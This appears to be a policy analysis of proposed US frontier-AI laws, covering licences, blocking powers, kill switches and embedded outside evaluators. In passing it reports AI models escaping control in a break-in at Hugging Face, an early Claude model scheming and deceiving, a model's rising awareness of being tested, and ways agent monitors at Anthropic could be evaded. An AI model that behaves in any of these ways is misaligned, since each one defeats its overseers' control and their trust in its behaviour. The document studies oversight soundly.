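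The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar weakness in a proposed AI framework. CAISI would have to test each frontier model before release, but it couldn't block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. The institute concluded that the rule would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. It also suggested that the government could run the tests itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. That might be faster and more independent than creating a private testing industry.

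Stopping a model after its release also requires a way to switch it off. In July 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A shutdown order would come too late for a model whose weights had already been published.

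### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters because tests of dangerous capabilities often give unclear results. Suppose that in the test case, 40 novices worked with the model and 40 with ordinary search tools. Twelve in the model group completed the difficult step, compared with five in the search group, a difference of 17.5 percentage points. With so few people, the usual 95% margin of error is also about 17.5 points, so the true gain from the model could be anywhere from roughly zero to 35 points.

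Now suppose the law allows a gain of up to ten points. The data can't show whether the model is within that limit, because the gain could be anywhere from zero to 35 points. Under a licence, the developer would have to prove that the model is within the limit, so the model would stay off the market. The model could be released under a blocking power, because an official would have to prove that it is over the limit.

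The result also depends on how much proof the law requires. The 95% standard is strict, and US agencies often have to show only that something is more likely than not. The official would meet that test, because these figures alone make a gain of more than ten points about 80% likely, so the developer would lose under either design. The choice between a licence and a blocking power therefore matters most when the law requires strong proof or when there is hardly any evidence.

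Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, whoever asks for an order in a formal hearing must by default prove the case for it. The developer would therefore have to justify a licence, and the government would have to justify a ban. Congress can reverse this default with one sentence in a statute, for example by letting officials block any model whose developer has not shown that it is safe enough. That power would work much like a licence, but only for the models officials chose to examine.

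The burden of proof also affects how developers test. Gaps in the evidence count against a developer that needs a licence, so it has good reason to pay for a large trial and give testers full access. Under a blocking power, those gaps help the developer, and it may prefer a small, inconclusive trial. A law that creates a blocking power must therefore also require tests and guarantee testers access.

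Courts can correct officials under both designs, but winning in court helps a developer more under a blocking power. If a judge strikes down a blocking order, the developer may release the model at once. If a judge finds that the agency wrongly refused a licence, the court usually sends the application back to the agency, and the model stays unreleased while the agency reconsiders. In either case, judges tend to defer to an agency's predictions on difficult scientific questions.

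A law could also require officials to go to a judge before blocking a release. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, described such a step in the House draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. CAISI would have worked with other agencies and outside experts to set the acceptable level of risk. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could have gone to court. Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from hasty officials, but a judge with no technical staff would have to decide between two sets of experts, probably within days.

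### From licensing companies to testing models

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems. That September, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. It proposed an independent body that would license companies developing advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4. To qualify, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents.

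This would have been a licence for the company, more like a pilot's licence than a drug approval. The body could have refused or withdrawn a licence if a company tested badly. But a company with good procedures might still have decided for itself whether each new model was safe enough.

A common objection to licensing is that startups, unlike established companies, can't afford the paperwork. S. 5616, a 2024 U.S. Senate bill on extreme AI risks, acknowledged this. As introduced, it says the government should make sure that new requirements "do not bar new entrants who will help drive innovation and discovery".

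Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Reports differ on whether it amounts to a licence. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a system would have to meet the bill's safety criteria before its developer could sell it. ObjectSecurity, a security company, wrote that a developer would have to comply with the programme's obligations to deploy a system, or face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. If the obligation is to take part in testing, a developer might meet it even if its model did badly.

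The bill's text fits ObjectSecurity's description better. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) states that the programme's purpose is to give Congress the data it needs for federal oversight. Officials would test models with methods such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Officials would then give developers feedback and use the results to plan future rules.

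The licence might come later, because the bill would give the Energy Department 360 days to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. In the version introduced in Congress, the plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. MIRI, a research institute that warns of catastrophe from superhuman AI, noted with approval that the bill keeps nationalisation open as a way to prevent or manage superintelligence.

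Testing first would help a licensing office learn which tests predict real harm, which it needs to know. But Congress would have to pass a second law before officials could refuse a release, and the models would keep improving while it debated.

### The MONITOR Act would require approval

Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. As Hashim and colleagues describe the bill, developers would need approval from a new regulator in the Commerce Department before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would do the testing.

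Under a release licence, the verifier would test the model and the regulator would decide whether it could be released. A verifier that found a model too dangerous could not block the release, but the developer would still need the regulator's approval. The regulator could also reject a favourable report from a verifier it considered too lenient. To do that well, it would need some technical staff of its own. Otherwise, it would have to accept most of the verifier's findings without checking them.

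The regulator would presumably also set the risk threshold, since Hashim and colleagues single out the FRONTIER Act as the bill with no binding federal safety standards. If so, the developer would lose all four powers in a release decision: setting the threshold, running the decisive test, judging the result and deciding on release. It could still write its own safety framework, but meeting its own thresholds wouldn't be enough for approval.

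In September, Schiff (2026) supported putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Schiff wanted a law requiring this of every company, since a voluntary arrangement covers only those that agree to it.

The deadline for deciding on a licence may matter as much to a developer as the standard for granting it. Unless a statute sets a deadline, the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to decide only "within a reasonable time". A court can order a slow agency to decide, but the lawsuit could easily take longer than the two months that passed between OpenAI's last two flagship models. A developer whose application failed could also sue under the Act, but by the time it won, it might no longer want to release the model.

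A licence that applies only at release also would not cover internal use. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems had not yet been released, so it would not have needed a licence.

### The SAFE AI Act would put officials inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act comes from Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. They published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft in early December. Hashim and colleagues judged it the strongest of the three main bills, ahead of MONITOR and FRONTIER.

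Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company used it internally or released it. The model would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

It still differs from a licence, because the developer would not need anyone's approval if the Secretary did nothing. But releasing a model below the federal standard would apparently break the law even if nobody had blocked it in time. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists civil penalties for violations. The binding standards would also help the Secretary in a dispute, because it is much easier to show that a model failed a published test than to show that it is unacceptably dangerous.

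Testing models before internal use would cover part of what a release licence misses. It wouldn't remove all the danger, because OpenAI's models broke out during a test.

The bill would also let CAISI require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", and to maintain a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A developer could then break a federal limit even if none of its models were too dangerous to release.

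If a model did something unintended that harmed a third party, its developer would be liable. An official's decision to allow the release might not protect the developer in court, so the developer would have a reason to be more careful than the standard required.

Hashim and colleagues consider timing the bill's biggest problem. The Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill became law in June 2027, they would start in December 2028, a month before a new president took office. Until those measures started, the government could stop a model that posed what Jacobs called a "serious and immediate danger", but it would lack most of the means to find out whether a model did. It would have to rely largely on the voluntary tests that CAISI already carries out.

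Jacobs's office says the legislation would include due process, which normally means a company gets notice and a chance to respond. Beyer said the sponsors were still consulting experts and the relevant House committees on the text, so the details of appeals and deadlines could change.

### The Senate negotiators' draft

In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a federal power to block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised a Reuters report based on accounts from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, were leading the talks with Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

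The draft would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain models that it judged unsafe, though the negotiators were still discussing how much power it should have. A developer could challenge a decision in federal court.

A duty of care doesn't set a threshold. In other areas of law, it usually requires what a reasonable company would do, and a court decides what that was after something has gone wrong, which is too late for a catastrophe. The blocking power is meant to let officials act earlier, but to use it they would need some idea of what "unsafe" means. If the statute didn't define the word, officials would set the threshold one model at a time, and judges would decide whether they had gone too far.

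The main dispute was over who runs the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. That would give officials their own evidence when defending an order in court. If developers chose the testers, officials might have to rely on data from the company they were trying to stop.

It was also unclear which dangers the law would cover. Cruz wrote that he was working with the other two on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. A law limited to those threats would cover the test case but not cyberattacks, the danger that led officials to restrict models in June.

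| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Licence | Binding standards and a blocking power | Duty of care and a blocking power |
| Who sets the limit | Federal regulator, presumably | Federal government | Officials and courts, unless the text defines it |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside companies | In dispute |
| Who decides | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Secretary of Commerce | Federal government |
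| If officials do nothing | No release | Developer may release a model that meets the standards | Developer may release |
| Appeal | Federal court by default | Due process promised, with federal court by default | Federal court |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Federal law would override state AI laws |

### Anthropic's proposals and the charge of capture

Anthropic has suggested a narrower blocking power. In October, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) described a confidential draft bill that the company had shown to lawmakers. A spokesperson confirmed the draft and said Anthropic had been advocating its proposals to federal and state lawmakers since June.

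Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. California's SB 53 uses the same numbers to define which risks a developer must write about, but the draft would use them to limit when officials may act. Requiring the risk to be "imminent" would limit officials further, as it would in the FRONTIER Act.

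Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of this kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. A power to block training would apply earlier than any release licence and would also cover models that never reach the public.

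Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". The phrase describes rules that end up serving the companies they were supposed to control. An expensive approval process could protect Anthropic from smaller rivals, and a company that helps to write the rules will know how to meet them. The October draft gives the charge some support, because it would limit the government's power to block releases, let developers pay their evaluators and override some state laws, all of which would suit Anthropic.

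The charge applies less well to the November proposals. A power to block risky training, or a compulsory wait after a big jump in ability, would affect the leading developers first, including Anthropic. Congress could also protect startups by limiting the rules to companies that spend billions on AI, as the FRONTIER Act does for its verifiers. That wouldn't help a startup that had just caught up, because it would need approval just as it became a serious competitor. A regulator could reduce this problem by charging low fees and publishing the general requirements of its tests, so that newcomers knew what to prepare.

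### Should federal law override the states?

A federal law can preempt state laws, meaning they no longer apply. Congress can set a floor, which lets states require more, or a ceiling, which stops them from doing so. Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act would be "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, also wants Utah and other states to be able to set their own safeguards.

An earlier House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2026, would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan, who led the draft with Obernolte, faced considerable pushback over it. LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote that Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill with preemption. Trahan joined because of the hacking abilities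 of Anthropic's Mythos model. By December, none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

Companies have a fair argument for preemption, because a developer releases the same model everywhere. If several states could each block it, the strictest one would in practice decide for the whole country. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Cruz has long complained of a chaotic patchwork of state laws. But the laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois don't let those states block a release. They require disclosures and, in Illinois, audits, which a company can prepare once and use in several places.

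Preemption could also weaken outside testing. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and if that included rules on frontier models, it could end the Illinois audits before they began. Officials would then gain a power they might rarely use and lose yearly evidence on when to use it. A better bill would preempt only state powers to block a release and leave state disclosure and audit rules in place.

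Anthropic's position on limiting state AI laws has shifted. In 2025, its CEO, Dario Amodei, called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation "too blunt" and asked Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish their plans for reducing risk. Anthropic's draft a year later would preempt some state laws, but in exchange for federal oversight that goes well beyond disclosure.

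### What could pass in the next Congress

When the new Congress meets in January, Democrats will control both chambers and sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills. Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee and Thune will no longer be majority leader, which should strengthen Klobuchar's position in any new talks.

Democrats plan bills on independent testing, consumer protection and companies' liability for harm, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which cited Reuters. The article did not name a specific bill, and there are several candidates. In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. She is in line to chair the committee, which would handle most of these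 proposals, so her preferences will matter.

A licensing bill looks unlikely to become law. Like most bills, it would need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto it. The MONITOR Act has no Republican sponsor, and Trump's executive order on frontier models says that its provisions don't authorise mandatory licensing. His officials restricted releases in June, but they improvised. They may not want a statute that forces them to examine every model, follow a published standard and explain their refusals to a judge.

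A blocking power has better prospects than a licence. Republicans were drafting one in the Senate, a Republican is sponsoring the SAFE AI Act, and Anthropic has proposed a version. Moran, the Republican behind the kill switch bill, has argued that his party should respond to voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. A power that officials use against only a few models fits that description better than a licence.

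The harder negotiations will be about when officials can use the blocking power. Developers will want limiting words like "imminent", and supporters of stricter rules will want binding standards and government testers. The obvious trade would be for Democrats to accept preemption of state AI laws in return for a stronger blocking power, but many of them have just campaigned for stricter AI rules, and their states have laws to defend.

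### The test case under a licence and a blocking power

Suppose Congress has passed a law requiring a licence like the one in the MONITOR Act. To qualify, a model may raise novices' success rate at any critical step in making a biological weapon by no more than ten percentage points. The developer applies to the regulator, and a verification organization submits the results of the trial in which 12 of 40 novices succeeded with the model and 5 of 40 without it.

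The developer argues that the other steps are as hard as ever. The regulator replies that the limit applies to each step, so the developer's own threshold, which requires help with the whole process, is irrelevant. The developer then argues that the trial was too small to prove anything. But the developer has to show that the gain is below ten points, and this trial can't show that.

The developer could run a bigger trial. If the true gain were only five points, the trial would need roughly 400 novices in each group to have an even chance of showing, at the 95% confidence level, that the gain is below ten points. This would take months, during which people would go without a model that may be safe. Blocking the model's help with that step and repeating the small trial would cost much less. Most developers would probably do that, and the public would get a slightly less useful model a few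 weeks late.

The regulator could also grant the licence against the evaluator's advice. It might think the trial was poor, or the limit might allow exceptions for models with large medical benefits. A licence gives officials the final decision. They can be wrong in the same way as a developer, or come under pressure from a president who wants the country to stay ahead of China.

Under a blocking power, the developer schedules the release for Friday. If the SAFE AI Act's main duties are in force, government evaluators inside the company have seen the trial and report that the model exceeds the limit. The Secretary of Commerce can order the release blocked, and the order will be fairly easy to defend if the Secretary has to show only that a breach is more likely than not. The developer can go to court, but it will probably add the safeguard first, since a judge is unlikely to rule by Friday.

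The same order would be much harder to defend during the first 18 months, when the Secretary would have only the emergency power. Under Anthropic's draft, the Secretary would have to show an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The evaluator's finding suggests a serious danger, but seven extra successes among 40 novices would hardly prove that such a risk is imminent. The developer can argue that it isn't, because novices would still have to complete every other step. The Secretary would also have to act over the weekend, before the model goes on sale on Monday.

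## Can outside evaluators carry this weight, and should the developer lose the last word?

Outside evaluators can't yet be relied on to make the final decision on a release. There are few of them, and they mostly work on terms that developers set. They are also experts in what a model can do, not in how much danger the public should accept. But the developer need not have the last word when an evaluator reports a serious danger. A regulator could decide those disputes, and only those, after reading the developer's written reasons for rejecting the finding.

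### How much an audit can establish

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels":

- Level 1 is the best the industry does today. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly describe a particular system.
- At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company.
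- At levels 3 and 4, auditors take still less for granted. At level 4, they could rule out that the company was deceiving them about anything significant.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody can yet audit at level 3 or 4, because the necessary technical methods and organisations don't exist.

The higher levels require much more access. Depending on the audit, auditors might need the model's internals, details of its training, records of how the company uses its computing power and makes decisions, and interviews with staff. Most outside assessments today use only public information and products. Developers that give more access usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, so readers often can't tell whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result.

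Even a level 4 audit wouldn't settle the test case. An auditor could establish that the developer had hidden nothing, but the developer and the evaluator already accept the same trial results. They disagree about whether help with one step in making a biological weapon is enough to matter.

Audit results also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and the software around them. They want each conclusion to come with a list of its assumptions and to lapse when any of them stops being true.

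Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more work if governments required audits. They also know better than almost anyone what developers refuse to show evaluators. Their account of current practice therefore deserves more weight than their forecast of how well a larger industry would work.

### What evaluators would need inside a company

Evaluators have usually tested nearly finished models over the internet, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

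Models can also change during training in ways that make later tests less reliable, and someone who sees only the final model won't know how those changes came about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites research on OpenAI's o3 model. During one stage of its training, the rate at which its outputs mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%.

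Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Developers have hosted or agreed to only a few so far:

| Assessment | Staff and time | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person for three weeks | Part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | A small team for six days | How OpenAI's models behaved in the Hugging Face break-in |
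| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them |
| Transluce at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |

The METR employee at Anthropic found several weaknesses the company didn't know about. Changing a single setting could mislabel an agent's activity so that Anthropic's monitors would probably miss it. Another bug left some agents unmonitored altogether, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours of hearing about it.

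The investigation at OpenAI was harder. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, had planned two days on site and needed six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, too many to read, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis. This cost roughly $400,000, and the agents were often unreliable. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report, except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms.

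In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about reports that the company had "restricted independent auditing of these failures" (Blumenthal, 2026). The limits that Charnock and colleagues describe partly support that complaint, though OpenAI let the investigators in and agreed to extra visits.

Charnock and colleagues recommend much stronger terms. Evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk assessors, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing any request. The evaluators would stay permanently and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive details but not findings it disliked.

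An open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets out similar terms. It adds that evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board, keep their funding even if their findings are unflattering, and report where their conclusions differ from those of the company's employees. The last condition matters most for a threshold judgment, and it would fill the gap in the EU Code that lets a developer leave a disagreement out of its report. More than 200 people have signed the letter, according to the *Governance* page of Transluce, which founded and chairs the Forum.

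OpenAI's new assessments fall short of these conditions. In September, Altman had promised outside evaluators employee-like access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers considered the November programme much more restrictive. OpenAI says it offers access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the programme broke Altman's promise but welcomed it because nobody had forced OpenAI to do it.

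The programme also starts with alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. That priority is reasonable after the break-in, but it would not cover a dispute about biological weapons.

### Are there enough evaluators?

Charnock and colleagues say that relatively few organisations are qualified, and METR comes up repeatedly. It has worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, has agreed to do more work at OpenAI, and in 2026 published a report on risks at four companies.

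There are about five frontier developers, and the EU Code requires every developer to examine four risks. If each developer needed a team of six for each risk, the size of Apollo's team at OpenAI, that would take roughly 120 specialists. This isn't a huge number, but they would need to understand both frontier models and a field such as virology or computer security, and AI companies want to hire the same people. Embedded work might also take them away from testing models before release.

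Governments can't easily fill the gap. The unit at the EU's AI Office, for example, has only 36 people. Unlike AI, nuclear power and banking have public inspectors on site. Charnock and colleagues point out that US regulators station at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant and keep a constant presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Those inspectors have a legal right to be there, whereas METR can enter OpenAI's offices only because OpenAI agreed to it.

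### Can evaluators afford to disappoint a developer?

Johnson (2026) writes in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, but that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. One pitfall is that evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate, and not only for fees.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum's independence rules, known as AEF-1. The employment check doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting work or pending job offers. The rules also let an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In Bak-Coleman's invented example, a founder gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, starts an evaluation organisation and receives a job offer from her company during the evaluation.

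The example is exaggerated, but evaluators do face such incentives. AI companies pay well and hire many safety researchers, so an evaluator may one day want a job at the company whose model they are testing. Longer disclosure forms and waiting periods would help. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before they accept paid work from a bank they supervised. OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and waiting periods in its protocols for the new assessments. A ban on everyone with past ties to an AI company would go too far, as Charnock and colleagues argue, because it would exclude much of the available expertise.

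Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer. A developer may not invite back an evaluator whose report embarrassed the company, and that threat can go unstated. Conflict-of-interest policies can't remove it while access is voluntary, but a law can, by giving evaluators a right to access or by having the state assign them, as California's proposed ASSURE Act would.

The OpenAI programme shows how hard it can be to separate outside assessment from contract work. Goodfire, one of its four assessors, studies the internal workings of models, and the main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire may do excellent work that makes OpenAI's models safer, but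 it would be a poor choice to judge whether OpenAI should release one.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what a company's employees will tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called it a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

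Korbak said the reason he heard for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

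OpenAI disputed this account, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't explain publicly what information the three had mishandled, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company needs to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, including secrets that would help someone steal or misuse a model. But a company could also use a confidentiality rule to punish staff for speaking frankly to an investigator.

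The dismissals could make evaluators' work harder in either case. An OpenAI employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong has good reason to say less to METR. The three researchers warned that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Under the terms of its assessment at OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from unverified rumors, but it also gives the company a say over whether Apollo can publish evidence that may exist only in an employee's memory.

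Current law may do little to protect employees who talk to outside evaluators. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but METR is a private nonprofit. A law that relies on outside evaluators should also protect employees who answer the evaluators' questions honestly. Companies could do part of this themselves by telling staff in writing what they may share.

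### When an evaluator and a developer disagree

There are few public cases of an evaluator and a developer reaching different conclusions about the same model. There may be more unpublished cases, because developers often have some control over what evaluators publish. Two public cases from 2025 come close to this kind of disagreement.

In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research had tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it, even inside the company, because the model schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic largely agreed about that version. It blamed a training problem that it had since addressed, and it released a later version. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing Apollo's advice, but it also decided for itself that the fix was good enough.

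The other case concerned OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model with published weights. Before the release, OpenAI trained versions of the model for harmful tasks to see how dangerous someone else could make it. METR reviewed the method and recommended, among other things, that OpenAI provide clear criteria for its Preparedness thresholds. OpenAI then published which recommendations it had applied and why, a fuller response than the EU Code requires.

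In its own account, METR compared an early draft of OpenAI's paper with the published version to describe how the company had followed up on the advice about thresholds. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers drafts confidential. According to METR (2025), this was the only material edit, and it didn't change the review's conclusions. Still, readers lost some evidence of how OpenAI had responded to criticism of its thresholds.

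No developer in either case released a model that an evaluator still considered too dangerous. The cases show that developers often follow evaluators' advice when they agree with it or when it is easy to follow. They reveal little about what developers do when following the advice would mean giving up a launch. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

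### The case for leaving the judgment with the developer

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes a process in which internal teams assess a model's capabilities and safeguards, and third parties can "complement and support" that work where appropriate. There are three good arguments for keeping third parties in this supporting role.

The developer knows the model best, because its staff have watched it through months of training and know which test results to distrust. METR called one flaw it found at Anthropic "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's systems. A regulator that overruled the developer after a few weeks of reading could easily make a worse decision.

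But METR found that flaw, after three weeks of work by one person with the right access. Anthropic's engineers had missed it, although they knew more. The company has also shown that its automated tests can fail. When its researchers deliberately trained a model to seek rewards in misaligned ways, the tests didn't detect severe misalignment, even though the model was very willing to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. So the developer's knowledge is a strong reason to make it share what it knows and to listen to its objections, but a weaker reason to let it rule on them.

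Another argument for leaving the decision with the developer is that responsibility should stay in one place. If the developer decides, everyone knows whom to blame and sue. If a regulator or an evaluator approves a release, the developer can point to the approval, and each party may be less careful because it expects the others to be careful.

The law can avoid most of this by keeping the developer liable after an approval. In 2009, the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of a drug's label didn't protect the manufacturer from a lawsuit over inadequate warnings. The SAFE AI Act would likewise make developers liable for some harms.

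The developer's best argument for keeping the last word is speed. Anthropic fixed a monitoring bug in less than a day, and few government offices can act that fast. Delay also does harm, because a better model might find security holes before criminals do or speed up medical research. People who would have benefited rarely know what they missed. Regulators tend to neglect this harm because the public doesn't blame them for delays the way it blames them for disasters.

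But much of this concerns how quickly developers can add safeguards, and nobody proposes that a developer should need permission to fix a bug or withdraw a model. The developer needs to wait only if it wants to go ahead despite a warning. The burden of waiting depends on how often evaluators raise serious objections and how quickly a regulator can deal with them.

### The case for taking it away

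The developer profits from the release, which can affect the judgment of even honest staff. They may have worked on the model for a year, own shares in the company and know that a rival plans to launch next week. Under those conditions, it is easy to find fault with an unwelcome test result and accept a welcome one. OpenAI gives a similar reason for hiring outside assessors and says they provide "additional protections against self-confirmation".

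Developers can reply that they also have a lot to lose, and that OpenAI slowed development after the break-in. Evaluators have interests too, since an organisation that exists to find dangers may get more attention and donations when it finds one. These are good reasons not to give evaluators the final decision, but they don't make the developer neutral.

The developer also writes its own threshold. If it then decides what the threshold means, as OpenAI did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an outside finding can't prove it wrong. Giving that decision to a regulator wouldn't solve this, because a regulator applying the developer's threshold would still be bound by the developer's choice of how much danger is too much. A legal threshold would limit the developer even if the developer still decided how to apply it. Lawmakers who want to take this decision away from the developer should therefore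 also set at least a rough limit.

The strongest argument is that the developer imposes the risk on other people. Suppose a company worth $500 billion would earn an extra $200 million by releasing a model now instead of after another month of work on safeguards. The early release adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $1 billion. But the company can't lose more than its $500 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $50 million. Even if it estimates the risk honestly, it can expect to gain at least $150 million by releasing early.

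The developer can answer that other people share the benefits too. If customers gained $2 billion from having the model a month sooner, releasing it early would be good for the world on these figures. A developer that captures only a small part of the benefits might even be too cautious. But nobody can estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance with any confidence, and the people who would die in a catastrophe are not necessarily the ones who benefited from the model.

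Whoever makes the final safety decision has to weigh one group's benefits against another group's danger. Governments do this when they regulate dams, aircraft and medicines, and voters can remove them if they do it badly. A private evaluator has no better claim to make that choice than the developer does. If developers should lose the final decision, it should therefore go to a public authority, with evaluators supplying the evidence.

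### Letting the developer disagree in writing

As a middle course, a law could let the developer depart from an outside finding only after giving a regulator written reasons, which the regulator could review.

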